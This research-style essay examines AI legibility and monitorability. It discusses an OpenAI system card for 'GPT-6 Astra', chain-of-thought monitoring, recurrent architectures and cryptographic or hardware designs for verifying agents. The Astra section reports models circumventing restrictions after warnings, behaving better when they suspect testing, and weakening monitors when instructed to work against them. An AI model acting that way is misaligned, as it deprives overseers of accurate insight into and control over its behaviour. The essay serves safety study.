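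A more basic objection comes from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. He asked experts on circuit complexity how much assurance a limit on depth gives, and they agreed that it gives little unless the limit is very low. Irving regards a depth in the hundreds as no real limit. Ordinary models may already be past that point.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

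The system card gives these figures for the two models:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Showed awareness in those tasks that it might be in a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

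The office figures are for models without OpenAI's standard policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The last row covers reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens and instructions such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI wants this figure to be low because reasoning that a model can control is weaker evidence of what drives its behaviour.

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning that leaves out what the monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes longer reasoning, but remains in a few tests. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI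 also found that its monitoring can become less reliable when Astra is instructed to work against the monitoring.

These results make the evidence of better alignment harder to interpret. OpenAI judged the coding tasks by reading the model's chain of thought, so less informative reasoning could lower the number of flags even if behaviour stayed the same. The tests with warnings and office work depend more on what the model did, so they are better evidence of a real improvement. But a model may behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of the same suspicion in 41% to 51% of its own Astra samples, depending on how long the model could reason. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it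 saw were not substantial evidence either way.

### What the developer gained

Astra is faster as well as more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Some of the time saved may come from the software around the model, which OpenAI updated at the same time. OpenAI credits the model and the software together with a 1.9-fold speed-up. Raschka notes that Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, although it doesn't use fewer at every setting.

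It is hard to say how much of this came from recurrence, or even whether Astra uses it. The news site The Information reported about two days before the release that it does. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the report. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports instead that the company's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops some layers, but credits its success mainly to better training methods and data.

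SMELT, a September 2026 study, gives the best estimate of how much looping helps. As Raschka describes it, the study compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, the same number of parameters and the same memory for earlier text. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Kahn mentions savings of 50% to 90% but names no study. Another experiment that Raschka describes suggests that reusing layers improves multi-step mathematics but hardly changes how much information a model can store.

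By the SMELT figures, a developer that avoided looped models would need about 7% to 22% more training computation to get the same result. That would cost a leading laboratory a lot of money, but the increase is tiny compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold increase for the weight-sparse networks described earlier. If looping were the main reason models are getting harder to read, developers could avoid the problem with relatively little extra computation.

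### Whether the architecture is to blame

Raschka doubts that it is the main cause of Astra's shorter reasoning. A larger or better-trained model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable because it writes less. On this view, one would expect any more capable model to produce shorter reasoning.

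Later evidence partly supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles results showing that models that predict text better before fine-tuning can do more without written reasoning afterwards. A model could therefore become less readable without a change in architecture.

OpenAI said in the September system card that it was quite confident architecture did not explain why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better text prediction and "some architectural changes" both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the written reasoning. The system card's claim was only about control, so architecture may still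 have contributed to Astra's decline by improving reasoning without a chain of thought. Redwood calls the cause unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

How much a developer must give up to keep its models readable depends on what is making them less readable. If the cause is a single technique, giving it up may take a fifth more computation. If the cause is general capability, a developer that wants last year's readability may have to hold back the model itself, and K becomes a large part of what it has to sell. OpenAI's November study points towards the second case, since it concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

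### A race to opacity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours to the report about recurrence. Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race. Pachocki did not confirm or deny in this response that Astra reuses its layers.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats the statement as reassuring, since a model with 32 layers looped twice is no harder to monitor in principle than a model with 64 layers. But a factor of two may still matter. The essay cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without written reasoning, so doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The essay expresses little confidence in the exact figure and expects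 an extra loop to add less than an extra set of layers.

Most of the alarm was about what might come next. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that Astra could meet Pachocki's description and still have an adjustable depth that OpenAI had set low for now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

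Some evidence points against a rapid race. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third improved the model too little to be worthwhile. The largest looped model listed in the essay, with 20 billion parameters, also uses two. More loops may not currently justify the extra computation, though nobody has published a test of this at Astra's scale. Other developers had also released looped models before Astra. Depth can grow in other ways too. Redwood finds the architecture of Kimi-K3, an open model, somewhat concerning because it has much more depth per layer than a standard transformer.

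The developers' position resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may want all models to stay readable, but may also gain by being the only one to use a stronger but less readable technique. The temptation is weaker than in the standard game because a developer that makes its model opaque also loses its own view of what the model is doing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations, and expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for progress.

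A developer that will hold back only if its rivals do needs a way to find out what they are doing. On 10 September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* suggested that companies regularly report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including models they use only internally. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They might not need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. A company could then show its restraint while revealing less of its design.

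### Copying

Rivals can train on readable reasoning, a disadvantage that the earlier comparison left out. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. A chain of thought is useful for this because it shows how to reach an answer. Reasoning that scored well in Roytburg and colleagues' test of usefulness to weaker models would probably also make good training data for a competitor.

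OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises a similar concern about pressure in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which declines to recommend that developers publish raw reasoning because they might then feel pressure to tidy it up.

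Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of campaigns to distil leading models, including by copying their reasoning steps. Kahn gives no figures for how much anyone copied or what it was worth, but notes that a model is harder to distil if it keeps part of its reasoning out of the text. Recurrence could therefore both improve a developer's model and make it harder to distil.

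If C is the average loss from copying per encounter, legibility pays when

$$qG > K + B + V + C.$$

The invented costs used at the start came to 0.6. With G = 2, adding a copying loss (C) of 0.4 would raise the share of partners that must reward legibility from 30% to 50%. C is also harder to control than the other costs, because a copier can collect the agent's reasoning as an ordinary customer, without striking a deal with the agent.

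For agents that deal with each other, hidden reasoning probably matters more than recurrence. Reading a partner's chain of thought seemed to be the easiest way to inspect today's systems, but a developer can withhold it, which can leave a model fairly legible to its developer and opaque to everyone else. Even evaluators may lack access. Apollo Research could see Astra's reasoning for two days, and compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

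### Pressure to stay readable

Some developers and outside bodies are trying to preserve legibility. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written jointly by researchers from rival laboratories, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum went further and recommended that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods of reading models are as good. It also suggested that a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but much less legible, though these norms leave that trade-off to each developer.

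OpenAI takes on some of the burden of inspection itself. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, which takes significant computing power, and says it has no current plans to offer a version that answers without reasoning. It has also said it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit, which the system card doesn't state, unless it finds new ways to show that alignment holds up. Pachocki wants binding safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, and told reporters that OpenAI had discussed possible standards with outside organisations.

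The UK government's AI Security Institute also treats monitorability as a research priority and tests models before release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the legal argument that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. But such tests and arguments don't bring customers to a developer whose model is readable. The developer would gain more directly if buyers insisted on agents they could inspect.

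Buyers who wanted to insist on legible agents would have little information for comparing them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers could publish: whether a model's reasoning is natural, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. In its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no developer disclosed all four.

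## Designs that make legibility cheap

A seller dealing with a buyer's agent usually needs to know only one thing about it, such as whether it will pay. Most designs for reducing the burden of legibility try to make that one thing easy to check, so that the seller doesn't have to understand the rest of the agent. They differ mainly in what the seller has to trust instead.

### A separate routine for cooperating

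In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, a person replying to a commenter treated a strategy as a kind of extended action. The agent picks a simple, openly written algorithm for the current interaction, runs it, and then returns to its usual way of deciding. Only the actions that need coordinating have to follow the algorithm, so the agent can become readable to one partner without giving up the freedom it needs with the next. The commenter agreed that this dealt with most of the worry about capability.

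In a present-day agent, a large language model could search for goods, compare them and haggle, while a separate program of perhaps fifty lines holds the key to the buyer's account. The program follows a single rule, which is to pay the agreed price when the goods arrive. The seller reads the program and ignores the model. K is close to zero because the model keeps all its abilities, much as the solver kept its accuracy when a separate translator did the explaining. B falls because the program doesn't contain the buyer's maximum price, and V is the effort of reading a short program.

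All this depends on the routine controlling every payment. If the model has a second key, or can empty the account before the goods arrive, the fifty lines are accurate but give the seller no assurance of payment. The buyer could swap an honest model for a thieving one, and the seller couldn't detect it because the fifty lines would be the same. So the seller also has to check that the model can reach the money only through the routine. That is manageable with one account and one way to spend from it. It is much harder to do the same for a promise to work carefully or keep a trade secret, because the model keeps or breaks such a promise in thousands of small choices that no routine controls.

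The commenter's remaining objection was that anyone can search a public routine for flaws, and a partner whose own routine looks clean may have hidden helpers doing the search. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a working routine earns 2 per encounter, an opaque agent earns 0, and a routine with a known flaw loses 1. If partners find the flaw after n encounters and the owner repairs it m encounters later, the agent has earned 2n − m. It is ahead of the opaque agent if the repair takes less than twice as long as the discovery.

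That allowance is generous only if each encounter has the same small stake. If the routine controls the whole account, one bad deal can cost more than hundreds of good ones earn. The owner can limit the loss by giving the routine only the money for the current deal.

### Proving one property

A computer can also prove theorems about a short routine. Until recently, such proofs took too much labour for most software. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

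In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a joint project with Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. One proof, for a library for RISC-V processors, rules out memory crashes in single-threaded test programs built from the library, for every input up to a fixed size. These properties are narrower than those the seL4 team proved, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable, but the narrower scope is about right for a payment routine.

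Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it hardly matters if a language model writes the proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, and the checker is a small program that people have verified. An agent that inspects its opponent can therefore use a proof supplied by the opponent's owner. DUPOC has to search for a proof about its opponent, which takes exponential time, but if the owner supplies the proof with the code, DUPOC only has to check it. The owner's effort is part of V, but the owner produces the proof only once. If that takes 1,000 units of effort, it adds 0.1 units to each of 10,000 deals.

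Such a proof would also help where agents see too little of each other to cooperate, as in the simulated populations below the transparency threshold. It can establish the one property that matters without revealing the rest of the program. But a partner still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one, because a routine that is free of memory errors can still send money to the wrong account.

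Nobody can yet do the same for the language model itself. When programmers write a loop, they usually have a reason to think it works, and that reason often supplies the key step of the proof, which is a fact that stays true on every pass and therefore covers every input at once. Training leaves no such reasons in the weights for a prover to use. Checking every input individually is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. It is also unclear what the theorem should state. "Never reads outside this block of memory" can be written as a formula, but "deals fairly with the seller" can't when the two sides negotiate in free text.

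Ordinary floating-point arithmetic is another, more mundane obstacle. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a model using it isn't a fixed function of its input. Its results also vary with the low-level software, the number of requests in a batch and the order of additions, and one changed token alters everything after it. A theorem about the weights would therefore not quite apply to the system a company runs.

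For now, the practical answer is to prove a property of the routine that holds whatever the model does. An example is the theorem "for every message from the model, the routine pays on delivery and pays nobody else before then." This theorem requires no assumptions about what the model writes and gives a strong guarantee, but only about payment.

### Agreeing on a format

Two agents that know what a proof of cooperation should look like don't need anyone to supply one. Critch and colleagues observe that the theorem that two DUPOCs cooperate doesn't depend on the order in which they try proofs. If both try the known proof first, they finish in a small fraction of a second. The shortcut is safe because DUPOC still checks the proof, so a wrong first guess wastes one check but can't cause it to cooperate by mistake.

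This design is less flexible because the details of the proof depend on how each agent's author wrote it, so DUPOC has to return to the slow search when it meets an unusual agent. Critch and colleagues leave open how much two implementations can differ before they no longer finish in practice. CliqueBot is the extreme case, since its check is instant but only an exact copy can pass. A usable standard would have to fix the form of the cooperation routine and let everything else vary. This would lower V a great deal, and would raise K only if the form ruled out something the routine needs.

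Critch and colleagues also sketch a version for human institutions, which they call a cooperative affidavit. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a written prediction that both will cooperate. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will, so the prediction comes true after everyone reads it. The argument is circular in the same harmless way as the proof for two DUPOCs. The affidavit isn't a contract and nobody enforces it, so nearly all the work is in inspecting the institutions and adopting the right policies beforehand.

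Agents that reason in words can also agree on a format. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested this with two agents built on GPT-4.1, a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposes a trade and knows details the manager doesn't, such as whether it is a hedge or a speculation. In one condition, the trader sends only the proposal, while in the other it adds a short explanation and four claims in fixed fields (its intent, whether the trade respects each of two risk limits, and its confidence). The manager audits some proposals at random by checking their claims against the truth, and rejects doubtful proposals that come without claims.

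Of the trades just within the limits, the manager approved more than 96% with claims and at most about 9% without. The explanations averaged 17 or 18 words, so this kind of legibility takes very little computation. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of the approved trades broke the limits.

| Share of proposals audited | Joint payoff with claims | Joint payoff without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 0.24 |
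| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits with keeping the trader honest, but their figures give little support for this. The payoff with claims was highest when there were no audits at all. In their model, if a successful lie gains the trader g and a detected lie loses it l, lying stops paying when the chance of detection reaches

$$\frac{g}{g+l},$$

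leaving aside small differences in the cost of writing. In the main experiment g was 1 and l was 2, so the threshold was a third. In a version with more temptation, g was 2 and l was 1, and the threshold was two-thirds. Auditing 30% of proposals reaches neither, yet only 0.4% of the approved trades broke the limits in the version with more temptation. Either GPT-4.1 was mostly honest for other reasons or the manager's rules stopped the bad trades without an audit.

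Another result is harder to explain. When the manager checked one random claim per audit instead of all four, bad approvals stayed about as rare (0.6% compared with 1.0%), which would mean that inspection takes very little work. But none of the one-claim audits failed, while 26% of the full audits did. If the trader's claims were equally reliable in both conditions, a single random check should have failed at least 6.5% of the time.

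The experiment supports the idea that a fixed form for claims can save good deals that a cautious partner would otherwise refuse. It did not test free text alone, so the form may matter less than the information in it. All the borderline trades obeyed the limits, so a manager that believed every claim would also have done well on them.

### Revealing one property and hiding the rest

In the sale with values of 100 and 60, a full inspection showed the seller that the buyer would pay, but it also exposed the buyer's value and so cancelled the buyer's average gain of 20. The buyer would do better to prove that it will pay and reveal nothing else. In outline, cryptography allows this:

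1. The buyer publishes a *commitment* to its program, a short string that fixes the program without revealing it.
2. The buyer proves that the program behind the string always pays the agreed price on delivery.
3. The buyer puts its money in an account that obeys only orders that provably come from the committed program, so it can't spend the money elsewhere or switch to another program.
4. The seller checks the proof. It still doesn't know the buyer's value, so it asks 60.

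The buyer keeps its average gain of 20. B is now zero, and legibility is worthwhile as long as K and V total less than 20.

The same tools can also help the seller. When proofs are easy to produce, low-value buyers can readily prove their value in return for a discount. High-value buyers then lose their gain, as in the earlier example. Buyers are safe only if something stops the seller from asking, such as a law or a standard format with no field for the buyer's value.

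A buyer can sometimes gain by revealing how much it values a good, if it can control how the seller uses that information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study programs that disclose private information only under certain conditions, and prove when such programs can capture all the available gains. A simple case is the sale with buyer values of 100 and 40, where an uninformed seller averages 50 and buyers get nothing.

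Now suppose the seller's program sets its price at 80% of whatever value the buyer proves, or at 100 if the buyer proves nothing. The buyer's program reveals its value only after verifying that the seller's program follows this rule. A buyer with a value of 100 then pays 80, and a buyer with a value of 40 pays 32. Every buyer buys, and both sides are better off, with the seller averaging 56 and the buyer 14. Buyers have to prove their values, since otherwise they would all claim 40. The seller's program also has to be legible to the buyer, so this design lowers B only if both sides do some inspection.

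### Proofs that a model produced a reply

The buyer's proof concerned a short program. For large language models, cryptographers can currently prove only that a particular model, fixed by a commitment, produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users might want such a proof because they can't currently tell whether an answer came from the model the developer names, a cheaper substitute, or an attacker who changed the text on the way.

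These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Much of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, the checker can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. For tables 4,096 numbers wide, the full multiplication takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations and the check takes about 100 million. Practical systems combine random checks like this with ways to link each step of the calculation to the next. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns only that the statement is true, so the weights can remain secret.

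Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside collaborators, and Pogorelec (2026) describes it in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg's Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token.

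| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Proving effort, relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
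| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two measures of effort have different baselines, so Sable isn't necessarily the more efficient system. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. It may not be the largest model anyone has put into provable form, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

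Solberg estimates that a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is enough to wipe out the profit on a bar of soap but hardly matters in the sale of a used car. An agent could also cut the cost by proving only a few of its replies. If the partner picks one reply in 50 at random, Sable's proofs roughly double the agent's computing bill instead of multiplying it by more than 40. To deter cheating, the agent must stand to lose at least 49 times what it gains from one false reply, so somebody has to hold a deposit from the agent.

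These proofs also involve a small K. Both systems need exact arithmetic, so the agent has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token differs from the original's 13.7% of the time. Solberg reports 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. Many of these differences are probably harmless. On tests of general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A difference of 1.7 points is a K of about 0.03 on the scale that put the legibility tax at 0.4.

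The more serious limitation is that the proof identifies the model but doesn't show how it behaves. A seller told that model M wrote "I will pay" still doesn't know whether M pays. The proof becomes useful once someone has studied M. An evaluator could test the model in private and publish the results with the commitment, and the agent could then prove that the same model made each of its decisions. This would address two problems that Kovařík and colleagues left out of their simulation game, namely that Bobble might hand over fake code or change the code after the check. It would not stop a model from behaving well in the evaluator's tests and badly afterwards. The seller also needs to know what instructions the model received, because the same weights can serve an honest buyer or a dishonest one.

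A cryptographic proof still leaves some checking to people. Anthropic's collaborators proved in Lean that the FlashProve protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Systems that need less computation check only a sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that commits to a record of the entire run in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. But each check leaks a little of the model, because the client has to see the weights along the path, and it can miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

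Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes zero-knowledge proofs for random samples of the work, with the model running in its normal arithmetic. This would remove the need for a whole-number version of the model, and with it most of K. If half of the calculation is bad, 20 random samples will miss it about one time in a million. Song uses 105 samples for each of three parts of the check, because a cheating provider can try many times. At these settings, a provider can still skip just under half of the work without risk. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth takes 691 samples for each part and about 6.6 times the proving effort. So far, Song has produced complete proofs of this kind only for models much smaller than Maverick.

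Song also points out a leak. If an honest agent sometimes fails to produce a proof because its normal arithmetic disagrees with the provable version, each failure depends on the agent's hidden calculations. A partner that observes many failures could learn something about those calculations, which would be a new source of B.

### Secure hardware

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in memory the machine's owner can't read. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs that fingerprint with a key from the manufacturer. A partner compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has approved. The machine runs the original model once and computes no long proof, so V should be a small fraction of what cryptographic proofs require, and K should be close to zero.

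An enclave could also solve the buyer's problem more simply than a proof. Both sides agree on an inspecting program and load it into the enclave with the buyer's complete agent. The program can read everything, including the buyer's value, or run the agent in test cases if nobody can understand the agent's code. It then outputs only "pays" or "cheats" and erases the rest. The seller learns the result of a full inspection but nothing that would help it set the price.

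Both sides have to trust the hardware for this to work. Song objects that enclaves move trust to the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and its resistance to *side channels*, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. That exclusion may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but it is a bigger problem between two trading agents, because the buyer may have physical access to its own chip. A host that neither side controls would help, but both sides would have to trust it too.

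The same page describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published in June 2025. A security chip measures each stage of a machine's startup, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called the scheme a sketch to start a conversation.

### Building a new agent together

Even after a good inspection, a partner may worry that the agent it inspected isn't the one that will act. In the 2000s, Tim Freeman proposed a drastic remedy on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Suppose agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs a certain program. A and B jointly monitor the construction of a new machine, A′, that runs this program. A then transfers all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B doesn't have to decipher A, because it watched A′ being built.

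The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that B could also hand its resources to the same machine. The two agents first bargain over a program that will act for both, then build a successor to run it, transfer all their resources to it and shut down. Dai conjectured that any cooperation possible between agents that know each other's source code is also possible between agents that can merge in this way, and vice versa.

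People in the LessWrong discussion turned this into a simple game. Each player submits a joint plan for both sides and a private fallback. If the plans match, the joint machine carries them out. Otherwise, each player follows their own fallback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players submit the plan "both cooperate" with "defect" as the fallback, their cooperation is stable for the same reason it is between two CliqueBots.

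The joint machine can also make a random choice for both players. If both want an indivisible item worth 10 to each, it can toss a coin, so each gets a value of 5 on average. Two separate programs can imitate the coin by each contributing a secret number and using the sum, but a player who sees the other's number before choosing their own can control the result.

Critics asked who would transfer their resources first, since whoever goes first could lose everything if the other backs out. Dai proposed building the successor so that, if B never transfers, it acts exactly as A would have acted alone and A loses nothing. A harder objection is that neither side can see what the other has kept back, such as a spare copy, a second account or an ally that still takes its orders, however carefully both watch the construction.

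Dai also did not claim to solve bargaining. The proposal was meant to replace courts, which enforce agreements, but the two agents would still have to reach an agreement. One critic wanted to see two simple programs merge without relying on identical code, when no general test could establish that they wanted to agree. Dai replied with a procedure of offers, counteroffers and supervised construction. This explains how a merger might go but doesn't prove that it would succeed.

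For today's agents, K may be the biggest obstacle. A successor can't take over both agents' work without their abilities. If it gets those abilities by including both neural networks, each side has to accept a large network that it can't read.

A smaller version avoids most of this. Two agents can jointly build a program for a single deal, give it only the money and goods the deal involves, and let it expire afterwards. The program is again a separate cooperation routine, but neither agent controls it alone, and because it holds the money, the model can't bypass it by making the payments itself.

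The table sets the designs against the three costs that they are meant to lower.

| Design | Capability (K) | Bargaining (B) | Inspection (V) | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routine | Near zero | Low if the routine holds no private facts | Low | The model may act around the routine, or partners may find a flaw in it |
| Proof of one property | Near zero for a routine | Low | One large effort, then quick checks | The theorem may miss what matters, and large networks are out of reach |
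| Agreed proof format | Slightly higher if the form is restrictive | Unchanged | Much lower | Unusual agents get no benefit |
| Fixed claims with audits | A few words per proposal | Limited to the claims | Low | Auditors need access to the truth |
| Conditional disclosure | Unchanged | Can become a gain | Both sides must inspect | Private facts must be provable |
| Cryptographic proof of a reply | Small loss from exact arithmetic | Low if the proof hides the weights and inputs | About 40 to 95 times the work of running the model | Identifies the model but not how it will behave |
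| Secure enclave | Near zero | Low | Probably low | The chip's owner may attack it |
| Jointly built agent | Low for one deal, high for a full merger | Depends on what the new agent needs to know | Shared supervision of the construction | Either side may hold something back |
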